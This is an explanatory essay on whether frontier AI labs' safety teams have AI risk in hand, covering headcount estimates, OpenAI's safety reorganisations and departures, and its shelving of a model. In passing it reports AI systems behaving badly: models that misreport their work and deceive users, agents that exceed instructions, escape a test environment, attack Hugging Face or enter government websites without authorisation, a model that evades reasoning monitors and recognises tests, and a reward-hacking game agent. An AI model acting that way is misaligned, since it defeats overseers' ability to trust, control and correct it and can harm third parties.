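# The assumption that big AI labs' safety teams already have the problem covered

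## What the assumption says and how AISafety.info answers it

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each has safety teams whose main job is to find, measure or reduce harm from the lab's own models. They study ordinary harms, such as a chatbot helping someone commit a crime, as well as the risks of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Some researchers fear that superintelligence would escape human control and could kill everyone. Some people who hear that the labs have staff working on this conclude that they can stop thinking about it.

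The inference is short:

1. The labs employ safety researchers.
2. Therefore competent people are dealing with the problem.
3. Therefore nobody outside the labs needs to worry about it.

The first line is true. The first problem is the phrase "dealing with", which can mean either that people are working on a problem or that they have it under control. Hospitals employ cancer researchers, for example, but patients still die of cancer. The third line makes a separate claim, because a lab's staff could be doing good work that helps only if governments, auditors or the public push the company to act on it.

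### Why a reasonable person might believe it

Lab staff can examine a model before its release, including versions the public never sees. According to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), a review of company policies by AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site on AI risk, Anthropic tests versions of its models without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, because a thief could remove that training from a stolen model, and OpenAI tests a version that very rarely refuses. An academic who pays for access to the finished product usually can't run either kind of test. Lab staff also have more computing power for experiments and can talk directly to the people who built the system.

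Much of the expertise is also at the big labs. Two of the biggest AI safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI when the blog Astral Codex Ten published *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. The essay supposes that researchers at those companies see building AI and aligning it as complementary, like building aeroplanes and keeping them from crashing. The comparison also illustrates the commercial argument. A manufacturer whose planes crash loses customers and faces lawsuits, so it has good reason to hire safety engineers and listen to them. An AI company whose model wrecks a client's systems is in much the same position.

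Commercial caution is a decent reason for confidence about ordinary harms but a much weaker one about catastrophe, where the comparison with aircraft makers breaks down. Aircraft makers learned from crashes that killed hundreds of people at a time, and outside regulators certify a design before it carries passengers. A company that lost control of a superintelligence might get no second attempt, and no court could make it pay for damage on that scale.

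### Who holds it

OpenAI came close to making this argument in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, had told Fortune (2024) that resignations had decimated the company's team of researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's name for autonomous systems that can do the most economically valuable human work. A spokesperson pointed to the company's safety record and its "scientific approach to addressing risk". The spokesperson also called debate about the technology crucial, so OpenAI was asking for trust but not telling outsiders to stay out of the debate.

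Improve the News, a digest that presents opposing views of a story without naming who holds them, printed a blunter version of the assumption. In this version, no one has "better insight into AI safety than the industry leader in AI", OpenAI has had the time and experience to get its products right, and worry about superintelligence is a distraction.

The most direct evidence that people in power believe something like this comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for halting the race to superintelligence. In an online supplement to the book, *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, they report often meeting policymakers in Washington who think the AI companies have their AIs under control. They also regularly meet people in the industry who say regulation will fix the problem. If both observations hold,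 each group is relying on the other to solve it. This evidence is anecdotal, though, and comes from two campaigners with a strong interest in the point.

The belief looks like a minority view among the general public, although the available polls don't measure it directly. Pew Research Center surveyed US adults in February 2026 for *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). According to The Next Web (2026), 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%.

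Neither question isolates the assumption. Gallup's covers any business that uses AI, including banks and hospital chains as well as frontier labs. Someone might also distrust the companies over jobs or privacy but still assume they would never build something that could kill their own staff. Other polls measure support for rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall), which reports an earlier Gallup survey, found that 80% favoured keeping government rules on AI safety and data security even if development slows, while 9% preferred speed. That result is hard to reconcile with a public that thinks the labs can manage alone. If the assumption does damage, it probably does so by keeping the officials Yudkowsky and Soares describe from acting.

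### What safety teams work on

"Safety" covers several jobs, and they bear on the fear of superintelligence to very different degrees.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. AISafety.info's *A case for AI safety* illustrates it with Coast Runners, a boat-racing video game. Researchers trained an AI to get a high score, expecting it to win races. Instead, it went round in a loop collecting power-ups and never finished the course. Capabilities work, meaning research and engineering to make models more powerful or useful, would have raised the score further. Alignment researchers want to know why training for a high score didn't produce an AI that won races, and how to train a system that does what was intended.

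Other staff test models for dangerous abilities. In 2025, AISafety.info described OpenAI's tests on biological weapons as covering five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and including whether a model can work with tools for ordering materials. Anthropic's policy at the time set one of its thresholds at a model that could significantly help people with a basic science background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such tests measure a model's abilities without adding to them, and somebody else has to decide what to do about the results.

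Misuse safeguards are meant to stop users or thieves from doing harm with a model. Staff train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious use, restrict some abilities to trusted customers and guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Unlike capabilities researchers, who try to get a model to do more, they try to limit what it will do for people who would misuse it. These safeguards have a mixed record. Users found ways around ChatGPT's within days of its release.

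The labs also have policies on who makes safety decisions. Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve the release of a model that might have crossed a danger threshold. Google DeepMind required a "safety case", a formal argument that the company had sufficiently reduced the risk, and its AGI Safety Council had to approve it.

*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a news item from coverage of Elon Musk's legal fight with the company, reports board member Zico Kolter's list of OpenAI's safety teams: a safety systems team for guardrails and evaluations, a preparedness team, an alignment team, a model policy team that writes the specification for how models should behave, and other teams for investigations.

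Some of these jobs are clearly distinct from capabilities work, but alignment is hard to separate from it. A model that follows instructions well is both better aligned and a better product. Astral Codex Ten's author calls the two fields poorly differentiated. *What just happened?*, a critical history of the past decade's alignment research, argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities, and that the distinction lost most of its meaning as a result. That seems too strong for safety work as a whole, since testing whether a model can help with anthrax doesn't make it more powerful. But the distinction is unclear for alignment, the part of safety work that matters most for superintelligence. AISafety.info also found that the three big labs' policies dealt with misuse more than with misalignment. A lab could therefore have a large safety staff but few people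 working on misalignment, which outsiders fear most.

### AISafety.info's reply

Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started AISafety.info, also known as Stampy, as an interactive set of questions and answers on existential risk from AI. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* reported 280 live answers at that point, with hundreds more in draft. Volunteers developed the site, and small teams of paid editors worked on the text for three months at a time. Its contributors write to help prevent an AI catastrophe, so the site is a work of persuasion as well as reference.

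AISafety.info's *Are Google, OpenAI, etc. aware of the risk?* addresses the assumption most directly, and most of it concedes that the companies are aware of the risk. OpenAI's founders set it up to counter the risks of superintelligence, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic to focus on safety. Many people at these companies find the arguments for danger convincing, few genuinely oppose work on it, and leaders and employees have signed a statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The entry challenges the assumption only in its last sentence, which states that as of 2024 most of the companies' effort went to capabilities research rather than safety.

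This rebuttal is thin. The entry gives no figures for the split, and 2024 is a long time ago in this field. More importantly, a lopsided split doesn't show that the smaller part is too small. Aircraft makers presumably spend more on building planes than on preventing crashes, and flying is safe. To show that the problem is not in hand, one also needs some idea of how hard it is and how far along the researchers are.

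*A case for AI safety* calls safety research "comparatively underfunded and understaffed". It adds that companies feel intense pressure to release products quickly and that nobody knows how the most advanced systems work inside. It also says that many employees think everyone should slow down together, but that no mechanism exists for doing so.

Statements by the executives who employ the safety teams, collected in AISafety.info's *Experts are highly concerned*, are a better reply to the second step. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", though he has since said less about such dangers, and by October 2025 his figure was 2%. These estimates are rough, and Amodei's covers more than alignment failure. Still, an executive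 who employs some of the field's best-known safety researchers and gives such odds does not believe they have the problem covered.

Critics elsewhere often cite headcounts and resignations. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Others point to the departures from OpenAI that Kokotajlo described, or to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in protest at the race with OpenAI (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Such evidence is easier to grasp than the state of alignment research, but alone it proves less than critics tend to assume, because a small team can succeed and people leave jobs for many reasons.

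### Four questions

Whether the inference holds depends on facts about the labs, which fall under four questions.

1. Are there enough people? The answer shifts with the definition. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, foresaw 5 to 10% of employees in security and adjacent work, and a count that includes them will look very different from a count of alignment researchers.

2. Can they stop a release? On paper, often yes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that have published safety policies. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as AISafety.info described it, called for the company to delay a release if it could not put the required safeguards in place, and OpenAI's allowed the release of a "high" risk model only with sufficient safeguards. But the companies write these policies and can rewrite them. By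 October 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all reserved the right to relax safeguards if a rival was about to build dangerous AI without them.

3. Do they have a method that works? Extra staff and a veto help only so much if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. AISafety.info's reviewers judged OpenAI's framework to be closer to a specification with tests than a plan: one of its safeguards amounts to making the model robust against users who try to trick it, with no account of how. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), from a research institute that has long been pessimistic about alignment, examined five companies' documents and found no adequate strategy for catastrophic risk in any of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

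4. Can outsiders check? Someone with no access to a lab has to take the other three answers largely on trust. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action on AI risk, had seven reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators in 2026. Existential safety came out as the weakest category across the industry, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers worked mostly from published policies, research and press reports, plus a survey that the institute sent to the companies. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return it.

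## How many people at the labs work on safety

The companies could answer most of this question by publishing their safety headcounts. In a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked each lab to name its technical safety teams, separate immediate product safety from longer-term research, and give the number of full-time technical staff. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number, "10+", all of them working on immediate product safety. Anthropic named four teams "and more", OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects under two leaders, and Meta named two teams. The published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind.

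Outsiders have made their own estimates by counting safety jobs, guessing the size of teams from their research, or sorting the labs' publications by topic. For OpenAI, the two available headcounts differ by a factor of 13.

### Olson's 3.4%

Olson calls the count behind the transatlantic-flight comparison "a rough estimate". The column is behind a paywall and its free opening gives no totals. The numbers in circulation come from a secondary page, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which reports that Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That gives a safety share, the fraction of staff that a count classes as safety, of

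373 ÷ 11,000 = 3.4%,

or about one employee in 30.

Mentat puts about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. The OpenAI figure has some support, because the news item that included board member Zico Kolter's list of safety teams gave the same total.

The main weakness is that, as Mentat points out, outsiders don't know what Olson counted as a safety job. Security staff alone could change the result a lot. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If 5 to 10% of them work in security and adjacent jobs, as the company expected in its 2025 policy, that is 265 to 530 people at one lab, compared with 373 at all four labs in Olson's count.

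### A much smaller count

An independent tally of the whole AI safety field from September 2025 includes about 620 full-time technical workers at active organisations. Of these, 40 were at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Those 85 people make up 14% of the total and would be 0.8% of Olson's figure of 11,000 employees.

The compiler found organisations with an AI search tool and then visited their websites. For the big labs, the compiler read research agendas and published work and estimated how many people had produced it. The count includes only teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It misses anyone whose work stays private and most of the people who run safeguards on products.

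When a reader said the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were surprisingly low, the compiler agreed that they might be underestimates, since both companies had been growing fast. The list also has at least one mistake. It includes a nonprofit called Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The figure of 15 for OpenAI is hard to reconcile with the company's survey answer, since 15 people spread over eight subteams and projects would be fewer than two each. The survey came months later, so OpenAI may have hired in between, but 15 still looks too low even for a narrow definition of safety research.

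### What the definition does to the result

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tetley (2026). None of the counts lists researchers separately, so the last two columns below are based on assumptions.

| Safety staff at OpenAI | Share of all 4,500 staff | If half the staff are researchers | If a quarter are researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 | 4.4% | 8.9% | 17.8% |
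| 15 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

A critic can thus say that one OpenAI employee in 300 works on safety, while a defender can say that more than one researcher in six does. The defender's figure is probably too high, because it excludes non-researchers from the total but not from the 200 people counted as working on safety, who probably include policy writers and investigators. If only half of the 200 do research, the share falls from 17.8% to 8.9%.

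Tetley reports that OpenAI plans to have about 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. It would then need about 356 safety staff to keep 4.4% of its employees on safety.

### What a lab could say in reply

One reply is that a share of all staff includes many sales and operations employees, who have nothing to do with building models. Job adverts give this some support. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related work made up 31% of Anthropic's open roles in early March and 28% of OpenAI's. If 31% of the staff at all four labs worked in sales, excluding them would leave about 7,600 people and raise Olson's 3.4% to 4.9%.

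Even that is probably too generous. A year earlier, sales made up only 17% of openings at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI, so existing staff are likely to include fewer salespeople than the adverts suggest. The reply hardly applies to Google DeepMind, because Google's existing sales organisation handles distribution for Gemini. The adverts also don't give a reliable estimate of the number of researchers. Research made up 7% of OpenAI's openings. If it made up the same share of the workforce, OpenAI would have 315 researchers, and the 200 safety staff would equal nearly two-thirds of that number, which is hard to believe.

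A better objection to the headcounts is that they miss safety work done inside product and research teams. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. The company told the Future of Life Institute that its response to such incidents draws on research, engineering, legal, communications and policy staff as well as safety staff. An engineer who helps to withdraw a faulty model has done safety work, but neither headcount would include that person.

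This objection weakens Olson's count, and it weakens the 2025 tally even more, as its compiler conceded. The effect depends on how much safety work happens outside the safety teams. If one in ten of the other 10,600 or so employees in Olson's total spends a fifth of their time on safety, that adds the equivalent of about 210 full-time people and raises the share from 3.4% to 5.3%. To reach 10%, employees outside the safety teams would have to spend an average of about 7% of their time on safety. That is conceivable, but a lab that claims it should show some evidence.

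Embedded staff also have to follow their own team's priorities. Former xAI employees described one such case in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. xAI had hired a data team to help shape how its chatbot Grok responds to users. In 2025 the company asked its members to sign a waiver about working with sexual material, and they were soon helping to train Grok for sexual conversations. It would have been wrong to count what they were doing as embedded safety work.

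A lab could answer much of this question by publishing full-time equivalents for each kind of safety work, including part-time contributions. It would also need to publish how much computing power its safety researchers get, because they can't run large experiments without it. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost three times the $3.2 billion it spent on personnel, according to EconoTimes' account of its registration filing. Even a perfect headcount would therefore leave out the larger part of the budget. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Neither page gives the amount that went to safety.

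### Counting publications

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke examined what three labs had published by the end of 2025 rather than how many staff worked on safety. A program collected the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. One of Google's Gemini models used each title to estimate the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no, then fitted a curve for each company showing the share of safety work over time.

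OpenAI's share had risen, Google DeepMind's had risen slightly, and Anthropic's had clearly fallen. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

That conclusion is shaky. A reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which the program had not searched. If the company moved its safety writing there over the years, the share on its main site would fall even if its researchers did as much safety work as before. Finke accepted the point and planned a second version. Finke had already suggested another innocent explanation, that the people working on products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become more vocal.

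Publication counts also tend to inflate the safety share at all three labs, which publish a good deal of safety work but rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because rivals could use it. A lab with 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects that published ten of each would appear to have a safety share of 50%, when the true share is 20%. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share. A short blog post counts as much as a year-long project. Safety work done within other teams is less of a problem here than in a headcount, since a safety paper counts whichever team wrote it. Finke acknowledges most of these limits and calls the link between the measurement and the thing of interest doubtful. The fall at Anthropic is a good reason to ask the company for figures, but it is weak evidence that fewer people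 there work on safety.

### What a share can and cannot show

If a reliable count showed that 3% of a lab's staff worked on safety, that alone would not prove neglect. Finding a way to align a model takes a certain number of good researchers, and that number doesn't rise when the company hires more salespeople. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 less than two years later. If it had started with 40 safety researchers and ended with 120, the team would have tripled while its share of staff fell from 4.3% to 2.3%. A falling share is more worrying for work on misuse than for alignment, because more customers mean more accounts to watch and more attempts to get around the safeguards.

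A high share would not prove that the work is sufficient either, since most of it could be about preventing misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI both have several technical safety teams, yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave each a D+ for existential safety, the highest grade any company got. One commenter on Finke's post argued that none of the labs does any safety work that could prevent extinction, and that the world would be slightly safer without their safety teams because it would be easier to get the labs shut down. Few people would go that far, but if the labs' safety work can't prevent extinction, having a higher share of people doing it would not be enough.

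### The gap between labs

The four companies also staff this work unevenly, which an average hides. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of members. This comparison is more useful than comparing xAI's two or three with OpenAI's 200, because the teams had similar jobs. A few senior staff at xAI were also responsible for product safety and model behaviour, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

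The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimates that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days in late December and early January, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Safety staff at X, the social network where many of the images spread, had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce such illegal images, and former employees say the company ignored internal warnings. More safety staff giving the same advice might not have changed much. Staff at X also had trouble working out which xAI team to contact.

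OpenAI's safety staff could do nothing about any of this, because they work on OpenAI's models and have no authority over Grok. The same would be true of a more dangerous failure. So anyone reassured by the industry's largest safety team also needs to know about the smallest, at least among companies whose models are powerful enough to do serious damage.

After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, although it had no survey answers from xAI.

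## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff so often that any headcount soon goes out of date. Between May 2024 and February 2026 the company closed three teams that dealt with the long-term effects of AI. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had closed a fourth, which OpenAI denies. Critics of the labs cite the closures. Six weeks after that report, the company held back a new model because its own researchers had found it unsafe. The model never came out, and defenders of the labs cite this as evidence on their side.

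### Superalignment and the 20% promise

OpenAI founded its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to align superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who had helped invent the training method that made language models useful as chatbots. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, Salib (2024) points out that this was a serious commitment because computing power is the company's main expense.

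The words "to date" limited the promise to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, so the team's share would shrink as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the team would have 2% of it. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never got what the company had promised, which fits Leike's statement that the team had spent its last months "struggling for compute".

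Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately, ten months after founding it. Leike left in protest, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". For someone who relies on lab safety teams, the shortage of computing power is probably more troubling than the resignations. The team looked well resourced to outsiders until Leike spoke up, because only the pledge had been public.

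### The other departures of 2024

Two members of OpenAI's governance team, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, also quit that spring. In Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained by August. The estimate comes from one former employee's memory, but it's plausible. Goldman names ten other people who had left. Together with Kokotajlo and O'Keefe, they account for 12 of the estimated 14 departures, if all 12 belonged to the original 30.

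It is harder to tell how much work stopped. Kokotajlo said that some who stayed had moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI had also set up a safety and security committee in May to advise on critical decisions, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board.

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. He had led the AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. OpenAI closed the team when he left and moved its members elsewhere.

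### The reorganisations of 2026

OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), an article on a small news site. Despite the name, the team mainly promoted the company's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, so closing it probably didn't reduce alignment research much. A more important change came within weeks, when safety staff began reporting to Mark Chen, the chief research officer.

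In July Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over, at first as interim head.

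The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Citing the newspaper, Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

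OpenAI's spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Both accounts describe senior people handling separate subjects, but they differ on whether those people still make up a team. The work continued after the reported closure. About a week later, on 7 August, OpenAI said internal tests could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on a later model's test results, still includes a preparedness assessment covering the three subjects the spokesperson listed.

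Constantin worries that no single team now has a full view of the risks. That matters for dangers that span several areas, such as a model that is good at hacking and also inclined to ignore its instructions. OpenAI says Jain has that full view, but she also runs the rest of the company's safety work.

### What departures prove

Salib makes the fullest case that the 2024 exits showed OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously. It has three steps:

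1. The people who left say that the risk from AI is grave.
2. For someone who believes this, OpenAI is arguably the best place in the world to work. It had the best AI systems to study, talented colleagues and a great deal of money, and its staff would be well placed to raise the alarm.
3. Leaving gives all of that up, so such a person would leave only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its support for safety work.

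Salib considers other explanations. One is that OpenAI had solved the problem, or had found that its systems would never become dangerous, and the heads of an obsolete team were trying to stay relevant. Salib rejects this because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to equally prestigious capabilities work. Another is that people inside the company honestly disagreed about the risk. Salib argues that even then, it was reckless to close the team after ten months while the company's own experts were still worried.

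The third step is too strong. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving to continue his alignment research. A rival with its own frontier models can attract a researcher from a lab whose support for safety is merely worse than the rival's, or even from one whose support is good. Salib also omits that Sutskever, as a board member, had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman was back within days, so staying would have been awkward for Sutskever however well OpenAI treated its safety researchers.

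What people said when they left is better evidence than the fact that they left, and they did not all say the same thing.

| Person | Left | Reason or view given in public |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | Made no complaint; was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Products had taken priority over safety; the team lacked computing power |
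| John Schulman, co-founder | August 2024 | Wanted to do hands-on alignment research at Anthropic; said OpenAI's leaders supported such work |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Wanted more freedom to publish, more independence and influence from outside the industry |

Only Kokotajlo and Leike blamed the company's approach to safety, and Schulman denied that this was why he left. Sutskever's friendly farewell is weak evidence that he had no such complaint, since OpenAI was then pressing departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. The company dropped that practice later in May, before Schulman left, though he may still have wanted to part on good terms.

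Much of the rest is inference. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he could not speak to everyone's reasons for resigning, but he suspected that others shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it. Salib took Sutskever's exit as a sign that OpenAI had turned against safety, though Sutskever had not said so.

Researchers who leave a lab because they want freedom to publish may be complaining about its restrictions. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what could be published. If researchers have to leave a lab to write freely about its risks, outsiders should be wary of what it publishes while they are there.

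Long-term safety research probably lost support inside OpenAI in 2024. The strongest evidence is Leike's specific complaint about computing power and Fortune's report of a broken promise, and the number of exits adds only a little. None of this shows that the work was badly needed. Goldman notes that the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun consider the fear of AI destroying humanity overhyped. They could agree that OpenAI had cut this research and not be troubled by it.

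### The model OpenAI held back

The best evidence for the labs came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Jain told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

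The second fault is closely related to something customers want. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and people pay for an AI agent that finishes a job without help. OpenAI therefore gave up a product with commercial value the day before its annual developer conference, and while preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August.

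Calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound powerful, so some people will suspect a publicity stunt. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, answers that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jain's explanation, that the model misled users about its work, was also bad publicity.

OpenAI also slowed down at other times that year. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. It paused training of its most advanced models again in the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. By then it had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation.

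Jackson calls OpenAI's decision "seemingly unilateral" and argues that the company deserves credit for it but should not have been the one to make it, because no regulatory framework lets governments assess a model and decide whether it is safe to release. A rival in the same position could have gone ahead.

The case also doesn't show how much power the safety staff had. Altman was already calling for the industry to slow down, so Jain may not have had to overrule anyone. It would be a harder test if the safety staff wanted to stop a model that the chief executive wanted to sell.

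OpenAI doesn't claim that a lab's own judgement is enough, which fits poorly with the idea that outsiders can leave safety to the labs. On the day it shelved the model, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success.) According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it later proposed shared rules for all labs, partly because a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors.

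### What the next release adds

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson reported that OpenAI had planned to keep using the same base model for later versions while it worked on the faults. The safety staff had won a delay, which allowed some time for repairs.

It is less clear how much they repaired. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's own test results. On most alignment tests, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model the company had released, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although it may be a milder form. An outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests, and the pass mark, to tell whether the new model met the standard or OpenAI lowered it.

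Matching GPT-6 Astra is also weak reassurance. Jackson cites a UK AI Security Institute report that found GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores under those conditions mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in use.

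OpenAI could reply that a release decision also depends on the protections around a model, and it says it gave GPT-6.2 Astra its strongest safeguards yet. One outside check did lead to a fix. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, got access to the model three weeks before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening when the separate filtering system was off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The update helped with misuse but did not address whether the model deceives its users.

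### Does moving safety into research help?

In July, OpenAI put safety and research under one leader. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than three months later, so the merger did not stop safety staff from being heard.

There is a good argument that being inside the research organisation helped OpenAI's safety teams. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so a safety team that saw the model only when it was ready to ship would have been too late. Staff who work alongside the researchers can change how a model is trained and stop a run that is going wrong. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so a model has to pass alignment tests before the company's own staff can use it. Such a check is easier to run from inside the research organisation. One leader over both groups can also move people and computing power between them.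 Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety in August.

But the same leader can also move them back, which is the main argument against the merger. Leike's team ran short of computing power even with a public pledge and a co-founder in charge. A safety group inside research has to request computing power from someone who is also responsible for the models' progress, and outsiders may never learn that it asked. Intelligibberish noted, when safety staff began reporting to Chen, that this arrangement puts safety below research instead of giving it an independent oversight role. Banks have a similar problem when risk managers report to the head of trading. The managers understand the trades well, but objecting to them can end their careers.

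The merger probably improves the daily work of making models safer but weakens the staff's ability to refuse a release. The two jobs don't need the same boss. OpenAI could keep its alignment researchers inside research and have the people who judge whether a model is fit for release report to the board's safety committee. That would also protect those people if a future chief executive were less willing to slow down.

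## Anthropic in 2026: staff warnings and an outside review

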